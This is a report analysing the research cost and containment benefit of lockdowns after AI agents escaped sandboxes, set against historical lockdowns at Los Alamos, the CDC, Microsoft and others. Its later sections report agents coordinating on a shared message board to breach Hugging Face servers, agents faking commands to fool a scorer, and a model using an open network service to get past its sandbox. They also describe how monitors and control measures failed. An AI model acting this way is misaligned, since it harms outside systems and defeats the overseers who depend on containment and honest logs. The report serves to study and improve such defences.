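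Kirlappos and colleagues call these practices *shadow security* because many of the employees were trying to be careful in their own way. One moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the copy, which felt responsible but may have left the data recoverable. Managers often went along with this because they too cared most about getting the work done, and the three managers in the study had no security training.

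The interviewers did not press people to admit breaking rules, so the real numbers could be higher. But the participants were volunteers, and people with complaints about security may have been more likely to take part. The figure of 43 out of 118 is a poor estimate of how many employees elsewhere would do the same, but it is enough to show that awareness of risk does not prevent workarounds.

A strict rule can prevent fewer failures than a milder one if enough people bypass it. Suppose that with no rule, a lab would have 100 containment failures over some period, spread evenly across its workloads. A mild rule prevents 80% of the failures among the workloads that follow it, and staff bypass it for 2% of workloads. A strict rule prevents 95%, but it is so slow that staff bypass it for 20%. Assume for now that a workload that bypasses the rule is as dangerous as it would be with no rule.

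| Rule | Failures among workloads that follow it | Failures among workloads that bypass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Mild | 19.6 | 2 | 21.6 |
| Strict | 4 | 20 | 24 |

With these invented numbers, the strict rule is better only if staff bypass it for less than about 17% of workloads. Above that, the lab gets a larger research slowdown and less containment.

A rule that staff bypass may also be worse than no rule, because bypassing moves work to places where nobody is monitoring it. If bypassing doubles the danger of a workload, the strict rule lets through 44 failures and the mild one 23.6. In that case, the strict rule is better only if staff bypass it for less than about 10% of workloads.

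The table also treats every workload as separate. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so one badly guarded workload could have helped agents in well-guarded ones. When agents can share information this way, workarounds in a few workloads can do disproportionate damage.

Before choosing between a stricter rule and a milder one, a lab needs to estimate how often people will bypass each. The milder rule will not always be the better choice. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend treating workarounds as information about which rules do not fit the work. At the multinational, eight employees felt that the security problems they reported went unnoticed, and people who expect no answer have little reason to report the next problem. A lab that only punishes workarounds will probably hear about fewer of them, even though people still use them as often.

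### Waiting for approval

Approvals can become a bottleneck in a lockdown because so many people need one at the same time. OpenAI's staff, for example, reviewed the paused workloads one by one. Suppose a review team can handle 10 requests a day and receives 8 on average. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing model gives an average of half a day from request to decision. At 9.5 requests a day, the average rises to two days. If a lockdown doubles requests from 8 to 16 a day, the backlog grows by six requests a day, and after ten working days a new request will wait about six days.

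DORA, Google's research program on how organizations build and release software, has tried to find out whether approvals for changes to ordinary software reduce failures enough to justify the wait. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* drew on a survey of almost 1,000 people, mainly engineers and managers. Those whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and around half of their changes caused problems that needed fixing. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

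DORA's explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them together, and larger releases carry more risk. It warns that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals, and that this will probably make matters worse. The same could happen in a lockdown. If every request takes a week, researchers have good reason to combine ten sandbox changes into one request, and the reviewer then has to spot any dangerous ones among them.

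The survey does not prove that approvals cause poor performance. A company may set up an approval board because its software is already unreliable. Size could matter too, since DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which it attributed to their tightly connected systems as well as their heavy procedures. The data are also self-reported. The approval items in DORA's *Survey Questions* include statements about whether a senior manager must approve significant changes and whether respondents feel confident of getting changes through in time.

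DORA's result is also hard to apply to containment because the survey counted a change as failed if it degraded a service, for example by causing an outage. It did not measure break-ins, and a change that gives a sandbox a route to the internet may run without causing any such problem. DORA recommends that teammates review each other's changes instead of sending them to an outside board. Teammates may well be better at finding bugs, but they may also want the same network exception as the person who requested it. DORA's evidence therefore casts doubt on whether outside boards catch faulty code, but much less on whether independent reviewers catch dangerous access.

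Respondents who understood their organization's approval process, and were confident of getting through it in good time, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. This too is a correlation, but a lab loses almost nothing by publishing what a request must contain and how long a decision should take. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also suggests recording how long changes wait for outside approval and separating the figures by level of risk. In a lockdown, those records would show directly how much delay the approvals cause.

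### Controls that add no steps

Most of the evidence so far concerns rules that require extra effort, but a well-designed control may require none. At the multinational, 19 employees said they behaved securely because doing so took little effort or came with another change at work. One described a new wing with shared desks, where people could not leave papers out because they did not know where they would sit the next day. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues more generally that people are much more likely to act securely when security is the default and the insecure option takes more time or effort.

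Some controls even save time. In models run by Steves and colleagues, a password manager cut a login from about 14 seconds to about 5, after an initial login of about 10 seconds. The manager also makes it practical to use a long, different password for every system.

DORA recommends building security controls into the shared platform and tools that software developers use, so that nobody has to check them by hand for each change. Several of OpenAI's restrictions could work this way. If the container service automatically puts every workload in a virtual machine, the researcher has no form to fill in and no reason to look for a way around the restriction. A store of approved software packages could be almost as convenient as the server it replaces, if someone keeps it well stocked.

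If a task depends on live web pages, no interface can make up for closing the network, although stored copies of the pages may sometimes be enough. Controls that researchers never notice can still slow their jobs or use computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

Good defaults also take time to build, which is a problem in an emergency. OpenAI had to shut down its container service before it had a convenient replacement. Friction is probably worst in the first weeks and should fall as engineers finish the new environments. That is a reason to start with the approved ways of working that most researchers need, because people with no approved way to do their jobs are the most likely to find workarounds.

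### From permanent rules to a sudden lockdown

The people in these studies lived with permanent rules, and none of the studies followed a group through a sudden lockdown. Some differences between their workplaces and an AI lab should make workarounds less common in the lab. An employee can ignore a policy on memory sticks without any technical skill, but a researcher cannot connect a workload on a closed network to the internet just by ignoring a rule. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that hard technical controls may prevent workarounds, but they expect staff to resent the controls. However, AI researchers know far more about computers than most office workers, and some have the authority to change the systems they use. Removing standing privileges, as OpenAI did, limits what impatient researchers can do as well as what agents can do.

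A visible failure may also make people more patient with security rules. At the multinational, only 21 of the 118 employees said that knowing about past security incidents had affected how they saw the need for security, but the example in the study concerned lost disks and laptops. An attack on another company by their employer's own models would presumably make a stronger impression. Staff may also put up with more if they expect the restrictions to end. Neither effect is likely to last indefinitely, and staff will start to see the rules as permanent if the end date keeps moving.

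Kirlappos and colleagues also warn that policies driven by past failures mostly protect against breaches that closely resemble those failures. A lab that has just lost control of a package server may guard package servers thoroughly and pay less attention to whatever shared service the agents try next. Staff would then use up their patience on restrictions that address only part of the risk.

These theories fit AI agents least well. The compliance budget doesn't describe an agent, because an agent doesn't grow tired of logging in. But agents, like employees, may look for another route when a control blocks their task, as OpenAI's did, and an agent's workaround may itself be a containment failure. To prevent this, a lab has to rely on technical controls and on how it trains and instructs its agents, because goodwill toward the security team won't prevent it.

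Agents could also reduce some of the friction for researchers, for instance by drafting approval requests. But an agent might find a way around a block without its user noticing, and a researcher in a hurry might lend it a login, as staff at the multinational did for colleagues. In a lockdown, a lent login could give an agent back the access the lab had just taken away.

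## What earlier lockdowns cost companies and laboratories

Organizations locked down their own work long before AI agents existed. Companies have paused product development after break-ins, and government laboratories have stopped experiments after accidents. Six of these cases have enough public evidence to examine what the organization restricted and for how long, what it lost as a result, and what ended the restrictions.

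None of the six lockdowns involved AI. The closest parallel to an AI containment failure occurred at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where possibly infectious material left the laboratories built to hold it.

| Case | What it restricted | How long | Documented cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | New code for Windows | Two months | Most of $100 million | Engineers finished a security review |
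| Los Alamos, 2004 | Nearly all work, then only the riskier activities | About a month for most activities, ten months for the last | Estimates of $121 million and $370 million | Approval of each activity |
| Google, after 2009 | Access to internal systems | Years to introduce, then permanent | No figure | It did not end |
| CDC, 2014 | Moving biological material out of high-containment laboratories | Two weeks for the first laboratory, about three months for the last | No total | Approval of each laboratory |
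| Twitter, 2020 | Staff access to internal account tools | At least two weeks | Slower user support, no figure | No announced end |
| Okta, 2023 | Work on new products | 90 days | Later product launches, no figure | A date set in advance |

Only two of the six cases have a cost in dollars, and companies in particular rarely publish one. The six also come only from lockdowns that someone documented, which favors large and embarrassing ones over a company that quietly restricted its systems for a week and lost little. No case had a comparable group that kept working without restrictions, so nobody can say how much work would have been lost to a second accident or break-in without the lockdown.

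### The suspension at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico maintains US nuclear weapons without test explosions. On July 7, 2004, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16, the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except what he considered critical.

The best account of any of these lockdowns is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Managers rated 341 of the laboratory's 384 activities as low risk, mostly office work and unclassified computing, and 25 as moderate risk. They rated the other 18 as high risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks. Critical activities at any risk level could get an exception and continue under special oversight.

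Nearly all work stopped for about two weeks, and over the next nine months the suspension gradually narrowed to the more hazardous activities. Three quarters of low-risk work had permission to resume by July 31, and all of it by August 18. The last moderate-risk activities followed in December. Only 78% of the most hazardous activities had permission by early February 2005, and the suspension officially ended on May 27.

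For low-risk work, supervisors met each employee individually and confirmed that they had done the required reading and training. Teams doing riskier work had to assess their own activities first. They found 430 problems to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. A board of 15 senior managers and government officials then spent four months or more checking the results.

Nobody knows what the suspension cost, because the laboratory did not record how much time people spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considers neither figure accurate.

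Most of the gap comes from how each side treated units that were partly back at work. GAO gives the example of a unit with daily labor costs of $10,000 that spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on hazardous work. When only the hazardous work is on hold, the cost of the suspension is $1,000 a day under the laboratory's method, but NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 a day until every activity has resumed.

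The laboratory's figure is almost certainly too low. It left out managers and support staff who were back at work but serving teams that were not, and including them would have raised it to about $155 million. It also relied on managers' estimates, revised in January 2005, of how their staff divided their time. By then scientists had spent months writing papers and catching up on low-risk projects because they could do nothing else. NNSA acknowledges that its own figure is too high. The suspension itself probably cost between $155 million and $370 million, or about four to ten weeks of the laboratory's normal spending of roughly $2 billion a year. That range does not properly cover the 3,047 later repairs or the future cost of delayed programs.

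Better records would have narrowed the range. The laboratory argued that tracking the time properly would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes and distracted people from restarting safely. In December NNSA asked it to reconstruct staff time from October onward. The laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the request. An AI developer has less reason not to keep such records, because its job-scheduling software already logs computing jobs. It would only need to label the jobs that a restriction delays and ask engineers to label their affected hours from the first day.

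Nanos said the cost should not be viewed as lost money, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. His view was reasonable, since the laboratory was paying people to find and fix hazards. But they were not doing research during that time, so the time still counts toward a research slowdown.

The missing disks had never existed. Investigators found that the laboratory's records listed inventory numbers for two disks that nobody had created, and that the employees responsible later falsified records to hide the mistake. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) notes that reports of this were circulating by mid-August, when low-risk work was resuming but most of the riskier work was still months from restarting.

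The disks were only one reason for the suspension. If they had been the only one, it would have looked like a costly overreaction and been much harder to defend after August. The student's injury was real, and reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year before the suspension. The false records were themselves a security failure. NNSA still imposed the largest fee cut in the history of the national laboratories on the University of California, which ran Los Alamos. CBS News reported that the university received $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million.

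### The CDC's moratorium on transfers

In June 2014, CDC scientists were testing a faster way to identify anthrax. They treated samples to kill the bacteria, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the samples to laboratories with weaker protection. Eight days after the transfer, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate from the same experiment. CDC director Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. None showed symptoms, and later tests suggested that the bacteria in the transferred samples were probably dead.

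CDC closed the laboratory responsible on June 16. Then Frieden learned that the agency's influenza laboratory had shipped a culture contaminated with the dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus to another government laboratory. On July 11 he prohibited any biological material from leaving CDC's laboratories at the two highest containment levels.

This restriction resembles cutting outbound access. Most laboratories could keep working with pathogens internally, but none could transfer material out, which is how both mistakes had happened. The restriction covered every high-containment laboratory at the agency, including many that had done nothing wrong. Frieden justified this by saying that CDC had dealt with earlier mistakes individually, including another transfer of live anthrax in 2006, and had never fixed the broader pattern.

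To resume transfers, a laboratory had to show that properly trained and supervised staff were using its safety procedures, such as those for killing a pathogen before shipping it. It also needed backup controls and had to accept unannounced inspections, according to The Scientist's *CDC Lab Resumes After Safety Lapses*. CDC first reviewed the laboratories that supported patient care. The tuberculosis laboratory got permission after about two weeks. It was a priority because doctors depended on its transfers to learn whether a patient had drug-resistant tuberculosis, according to Infection Control Today's *First CDC Lab Resumes Transfer Inactivated Materials Out High Containment Laboratory*. Fox News' *CDC resumes transfers from tuberculosis lab after anthrax mishap* reports that the laboratory had handled more than 500 specimens the year before.

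CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015) records that the agency had completed the process for 52 laboratories by October. That averages about four or five a week after the tuberculosis laboratory.

CDC has published no total cost for the closures. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reports that disease surveillance and reference testing would not suffer. But closing the anthrax laboratory halted shipments of testing materials that state laboratories could use in a biological or chemical emergency. The loss therefore mostly affected people outside the agency, and it would have become serious only in an emergency that summer.

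Some outside researchers hardly needed CDC's material. A scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Poor Oversight Catches Up with High-Security Infectious Agent and Disease Labs* expected her center's research to continue because it could grow its own samples. But she also expected the center to stop most of its shipments while she waited to see whether federal rules would change. If others did the same, the moratorium reduced the exchange of material between laboratories outside CDC's control.

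CDC's *Next Steps* reports that the agency also searched about 1,000 rooms and checked records for more than 8 million samples. The search found 100 vials of dangerous agents in secure storage but outside the areas registered for them. CDC has not said how many hours this took, though it was probably one of the larger burdens. Government Executive (2016) reports that CDC obtained an extra $7.25 million in fiscal year 2015 for priorities such as laboratory safety, but that money paid for improvements, so it is a poor measure of the research lost during the moratorium.

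The restrictions also damaged goodwill. In CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), an outside panel reported that some scientists believed they had worked safely all along and had been "swept up in corrective or punitive actions" meant for others. According to CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*, the panel did most of its review in August and September 2014, while many laboratories were still waiting for permission. Careful staff who feel punished may be less patient with later rules.

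One laboratory soon had to stop again, so any estimate of the losses from a lockdown should allow for the chance of a second one. On December 22, 2014, staff studying Ebola mixed up two sets of tubes and sent out samples that might have contained live virus. CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) found that the team followed an approved method for killing the virus that day but had no written plan for the whole experiment, which the rules did not yet require. The samples probably contained no live virus, and the technician who handled them did not become ill. The laboratory suspended transfers until it had completed a full review.

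### Microsoft's two-month halt

After a series of damaging attacks on Microsoft's software, chairman Bill Gates told employees in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. The following month, the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system so that engineers could take security training and review the existing code. The halt lasted two months, although *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the company had planned for one.

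More than 8,500 engineers took part in Microsoft's coding halt, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Bill Gates said in July 2002 that the company had spent over $100 million that year on making Windows more secure. The halt accounted for most of that spending, according to Fisher's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002).

Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 years of engineering time. Even if the halt accounted for the entire $100 million, that would be only about $71,000 per engineer per year, roughly a salary. The figure therefore probably leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by selling the product later. eWeek lists a delay to the server software in March 2002, and Microsoft released it in April 2003. The company has not said how much of that wait was due to the halt.

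Microsoft had spent $200 million on its wider security program by February 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003). The article also notes that the halt came two years into the product's development, so engineers were inspecting code written before security was a priority. The company could have done some of this checking as the code was written.

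After the engineers finished and the halt ended, Microsoft made the extra security work permanent by turning the process into a set of requirements, the Security Development Lifecycle. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, who worked on the lifecycle, recalls frequent criticism from teams when the company extended it from Windows to its other products.

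After hackers stole one of its signing keys and read US officials' email in 2023, Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative that November. It moved large numbers of engineers to security work without announcing a general halt, and chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. In April 2025 the company put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of engineering time, some 22 times as much as in the better-remembered halt of 2002, though Microsoft is a much bigger company now and some of these engineers would have worked on security anyway.

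### Google, Twitter and Okta

Google discovered in December 2009 that attackers had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Over the following years, it stopped treating a connection from inside the office as proof that someone could be trusted. Its new system, BeyondCorp, checks the person and the device on each request, wherever they are. Google's engineers say they limited the disruption by first simulating the new rules on employees' ordinary network traffic, then moving people to the new system once nearly all of that traffic would have passed.

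An AI developer could also find out what new network rules would break by first running them in a mode that records violations without blocking them, but the old access stays open in the meantime. Google could wait because it was redesigning its defenses over several years. A developer whose agents are still attacking its systems has to block access first and find out afterward what stopped working.

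Twitter had to act within hours on July 15, 2020, when attackers used its internal account tools to post a bitcoin scam from 45 accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The attackers had reached the tools by tricking employees over the phone. Twitter temporarily stopped many verified accounts from posting and sharply limited its staff's access to the tools. The limits on staff were still in place two weeks later, and the company warned that it would be slower to answer support requests, review reported posts and process applications from software developers. The delay therefore mainly affected users. Twitter does not seem to have announced when it returned to normal.

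Okta, which sells software that companies use to manage their employees' logins, disclosed in late November 2023 that a breach of its support system was much wider than it had first thought. Chief executive Todd McKinnon announced that security would come before all other projects for 90 days, and that products the company had promoted the month before would launch about 90 days late. This restricted what Okta's staff worked on more than what they could access.

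A fixed term like Okta's 90 days lets customers and staff plan, but reaching the end date doesn't show whether the fixes worked. Microsoft's halt lasted two months instead of the planned one. Okta followed its 90 days with a longer-term security program, so it probably had not finished the work in the planned time either.

### Full stops and selective ones

A week after Nanos suspended work at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy ordered its other sites to stop only operations with the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them all and confirmed they were secure. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million, about a ninth of the lowest estimate for Los Alamos alone.

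The real cost gap is probably smaller. Some offices reported no cost because they considered the counting part of their normal duties, and GAO could not verify the figures. The narrower stop also required less work, since offices were checking disks, while Los Alamos was looking for every kind of hazard and had more reason to expect them.

Much of the extra cost at Los Alamos came early. NNSA put personnel costs for the first two days at $8 million. At $4 million a day, the 11 working days up to the end of July would come to $44 million, or 45% of the $97 million in labor costs that the laboratory estimated for all ten months. This is an upper limit because some activities resumed before the end of July, and the two labor figures may not use the same method. Still, stopping everything while managers work out what is dangerous can be expensive.

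Most of the activities that Los Alamos stopped in that period were low-risk. If the laboratory had already rated its activities by risk, it could have left the office work running and suspended only the 43 riskier ones. NNSA's local manager had discussed limited suspensions at individual facilities with the laboratory's managers that spring, but they had not agreed on a plan before the director stopped everything. An AI developer could also rate its workloads in advance, but it would need to update the ratings regularly. OpenAI's package server, for example, would probably have looked like a routine service until agents used it to reach the internet.

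Managers can order a full stop without knowing where the danger is. Los Alamos found problems in many activities that had nothing to do with disks or lasers, and a selective stop might have missed them. The case for stopping everything is therefore strongest in the first hours or days, when a developer does not yet know how a model got out, and it weakens as investigators trace the route.

Exceptions can matter as much as the length of the stop. Los Alamos allowed one shipment of nuclear fuel to France, and its officials said that holding it back would have caused a delay of several years and $1 billion in extra costs, more than twice the highest estimate for the whole suspension. The officials had an interest in defending the exception, but even if they exaggerated several times over, it saved more than weeks of faster approvals elsewhere would have. Before pausing training, a developer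 could look for similar jobs that take minutes to approve but would be very expensive to restart.

### Which costs were temporary

Managers at Los Alamos and NNSA told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, about 14 months after the suspension began. The refurbished W76 warhead, for example, passed its final design review three months late but kept its September 2007 production date.

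Programs recovered partly by using up safety margins in their schedules. They dropped less important tests and design options and gave scientists less time to analyze results. The simulation team worked overtime. None of this had caused a known problem by late 2005, but managers admitted that an unexpected test result would have been harder to deal with. An AI developer could make up for lost weeks in the same way, by shortening its evaluations of the next model. Judging by the release date alone, the lockdown would then seem to have done almost no harm, even though it had led to weaker testing.

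Some delays did push back completion dates. The laboratory now expected to finish a major X-ray facility six months late, and NNSA estimated that delays to the design of a plutonium-processing plant cost $14 million. Other losses were permanent because the work had to happen at a set time. Los Alamos canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom then went into the field without it. Visiting scientists flew home and lost at least 135 days of magnet time.

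The suspension also disrupted other laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 weapon components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part, and Lawrence Livermore expected a routine check of detonators to run about a year late. Neither estimate of what the suspension cost Los Alamos includes these losses. If an AI developer locks down a service that outside testers or partner companies depend on, its own accounts will also leave out their delays.

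GAO found the smallest effect in basic research, such as chemistry and energy, where individual scientists often manage their own projects and have few critical deadlines. These scientists may in fact have lost less, since most of their work resumed by the end of October. But GAO's method would have had trouble detecting losses in projects with few deadlines to miss. Much AI research is also exploratory, so missed milestones would be an equally poor measure of its losses.

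The longest-lasting burdens came from rules that stayed in force after the emergency ended. Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 vaults, where security specialists counted them every day. In February 2005 NNSA allowed weekly counts instead, and staff still kept every disk in a vault.

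## How much containment the restrictions bought

A lockdown's benefit is harder to measure than the research slowdown it causes, because the benefit consists mostly of escapes that never happen. OpenAI has published tests it ran after the July intrusion, and outside researchers have studied how the agents behaved. The most useful evidence came by accident on September 20, when another model escaped from an environment that OpenAI had already hardened.

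Restrictions can reduce harm in four ways. Agents may try to escape less often, fewer of their attempts may succeed, staff may learn of an escape sooner, and staff may stop it sooner, before it does much damage. Roughly:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per successful escape

Faster detection and faster stopping both reduce the last term, since an agent can usually do more damage the longer it runs. Because the terms multiply, halving all three would cut expected harm by seven eighths, but each improvement prevents less harm once the others are in place. If expected harm starts at 100, halving the number of attempts reduces it by 50. If the lab has already halved the other two terms, halving the attempts reduces it by only 12.5.

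Pausing a workload stops its escape attempts only until the workload resumes, so lasting gains in containment come from changes that still apply once the models are running again.

### Fewer attempts

OpenAI reports a more than hundredfold drop in its models' tendency to compromise surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of a public product. The technical report attributes the result to "preliminary experiments", and OpenAI says only that the tendency "can drop" by this much, so the average effect may be smaller.

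The figure compares a public product's setup with the lightweight instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. It shows how much protection the company had given up by testing without the product's setup, not how much the lockdown added. OpenAI can restore some of that protection in ordinary training and testing, but not in every test of hacking ability.

Even a hundredfold drop might leave enough agents to cause trouble. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best source on how many agents took part in July. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

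OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A uniform hundredfold cut in agents would have left about 12 on the board and 7 in the attack. So few agents could still have been enough for several of the critical steps, since a single agent started the main board and a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials.

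The agents recruited one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but reasoned that it would help the group. To gather information for the others, some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The investigators think the group reached milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

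A dozen agents might never have organized an attack through the message board. If so, reducing the number of attempts would reduce harm by more than the simple formula predicts, especially if the lab also stops the agents from communicating. Removing the package server was probably one of OpenAI's most valuable restrictions, because it took away both a way out and the message board.

The investigation supports this view of the danger but does not independently estimate how much the restrictions improved containment. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside its scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved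 and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Fewer successful escapes

OpenAI's repair of the package server shows how little a narrow fix may achieve. On July 5 and 6, staff removed a shared login from new workloads, blocked the routes that agents had used to gain administrator access, and limited the requests that agents could send. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents got through again. The repair had lasted less than 47 hours, and cybersecurity evaluations had been running again for at most about a day.

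The broader restrictions of July 20 seem to have lasted much longer. OpenAI had reported no unauthorized activity by its agents between then and the September 20 escape, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Two months is a clear improvement on two days, but many of the riskiest workloads were paused for much of that time, so escapes per workload, a fairer measure, may have fallen by less.

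The public record may also be incomplete. After disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before July 20, so a period with few reported incidents can look worse once someone searches the logs. Kahn also reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

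Even if the record is complete, one escape in two months is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If escapes happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every six and a half years to nearly three a month.

The comparison could also understate the gain. A restriction that keeps the number of escapes constant while models become better at hacking is preventing more escapes than before. But it may stop being enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

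### Faster detection, with hindsight

OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on July 11, so the page would have come by July 10, about nine days before the alert that started the response. On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. Stopping the evaluation around then would probably have prevented most or all of the attack.

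A warning might not have stopped the breach. On June 27, two weeks before it happened, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI therefore had more warning than it would have had in its retrospective test, and the warning did not help. Under the August rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule may help more than the better detector.

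The retrospective result also combines the effects of two changes to the monitoring. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack. Extending monitoring to those evaluations is a real improvement that depends little on hindsight. But OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognizing that type of behavior, then tested the monitor on the same incident.

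Testing an updated monitor on transcripts of the incident that prompted the update overstates how much it has improved. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of escape, and the monitor originally catches five of them. An incident involves two of the kinds it misses, and engineers train it to recognize both. Its detection rate rises from 0% to 100% on transcripts of that incident, but only from 50% to 70% across all future escapes.

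OpenAI could find out how much of its monitor's improvement will carry over by running the pre-July monitor on the July transcripts and the new monitor on incidents that nobody used to improve it. OpenAI would also need to report false alarms, because a monitor that flags every run would catch every escape.

Testing a new monitor on old transcripts can't show how agents would react to it. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had successfully made it look as though it ran a different command from the real one. All the tampering they saw was small in scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads it. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. But agents that knew a monitor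 could end their runs would have more reason to hide what they were doing.

The hundredfold result has a similar weakness because OpenAI built that evaluation after the incident, around behavior it already knew about, using ExploitGym tasks that had brought out the behavior unusually strongly. Telling a model to stay within bounds may work very well against a known form of cheating but less well when the model doesn't recognize that it is crossing a boundary.

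### The escape on September 20

The September escape was an unplanned test of OpenAI's containment. An internal research model was working in a training sandbox that should have had no internet access. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. When its search tool kept returning irrelevant material, it tried ordinary search engines, but the sandbox blocked them. It then found a network service that the filters had left open and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

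After a test question showed that the route worked, the model sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues about the author. The other four were about running web searches, loading pages and other possible ways out of the sandbox. Most of the answers were unhelpful, and the model told its user that it could not identify the author.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

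| | July intrusion | September 20 escape |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack on Hugging Face | One |
| Time from internet access to the alert that led to a stop | About 11 days | About 12 minutes |
| Time from that alert until staff stopped, or began stopping, the runs | About 5.5 hours | About 2.5 hours |
| Damage to outside systems | Commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers, and other intrusions | None reported |

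The restrictions only partly explain why the September incident did less damage. The July agents were trying to complete hacking tasks, while the September model was trying to name a blogger. A model with a hacking task might have done much more damage through the same opening. Still, the July restrictions had removed the package server and blocked the direct routes, which left the September model with a slow and awkward connection.

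The faster alert is stronger evidence of a gain. The September model had no message board and did not break into a server, so its behavior was quite different from July's. The monitor's improvement was therefore not limited to recognizing the Hugging Face attack. But it was not fully reliable, and it underrated the seriousness of other internet requests in OpenAI's logs. Some of these had received a reply saying that the outside service had shut down, and the monitor sometimes treated them as failed attempts to reach the internet, even though the reply proved they had succeeded.

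By September, most of the remaining delay came from stopping the run. The model had a working connection for roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes, and more than 90% of that time came after the alert, so a perfect detector would have shortened it by only 12 minutes. If staff had paused the run within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for severe alerts, the escape would have lasted about 42 minutes.

Two and a half hours can matter a lot when an agent is good at hacking. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The slow stop on July 19 also gave them time to take over an OpenAI cluster.

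Before the September run, OpenAI had written a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Zinner quotes the company's summary of its two assumptions. The first, that the model could not reach the live internet, was wrong. The second, that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, was true of this run but not reliably true of the other requests in the logs. A separate detector for unusual traffic should have provided a backup, but its settings excluded the environment where the model was running.

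The summary contains no assumption about what would happen after an alert, although the full safety case may. OpenAI says the failed automatic stop led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped." People were supposed to back up the automatic system, but its failure seems to have made them less sure what to do.

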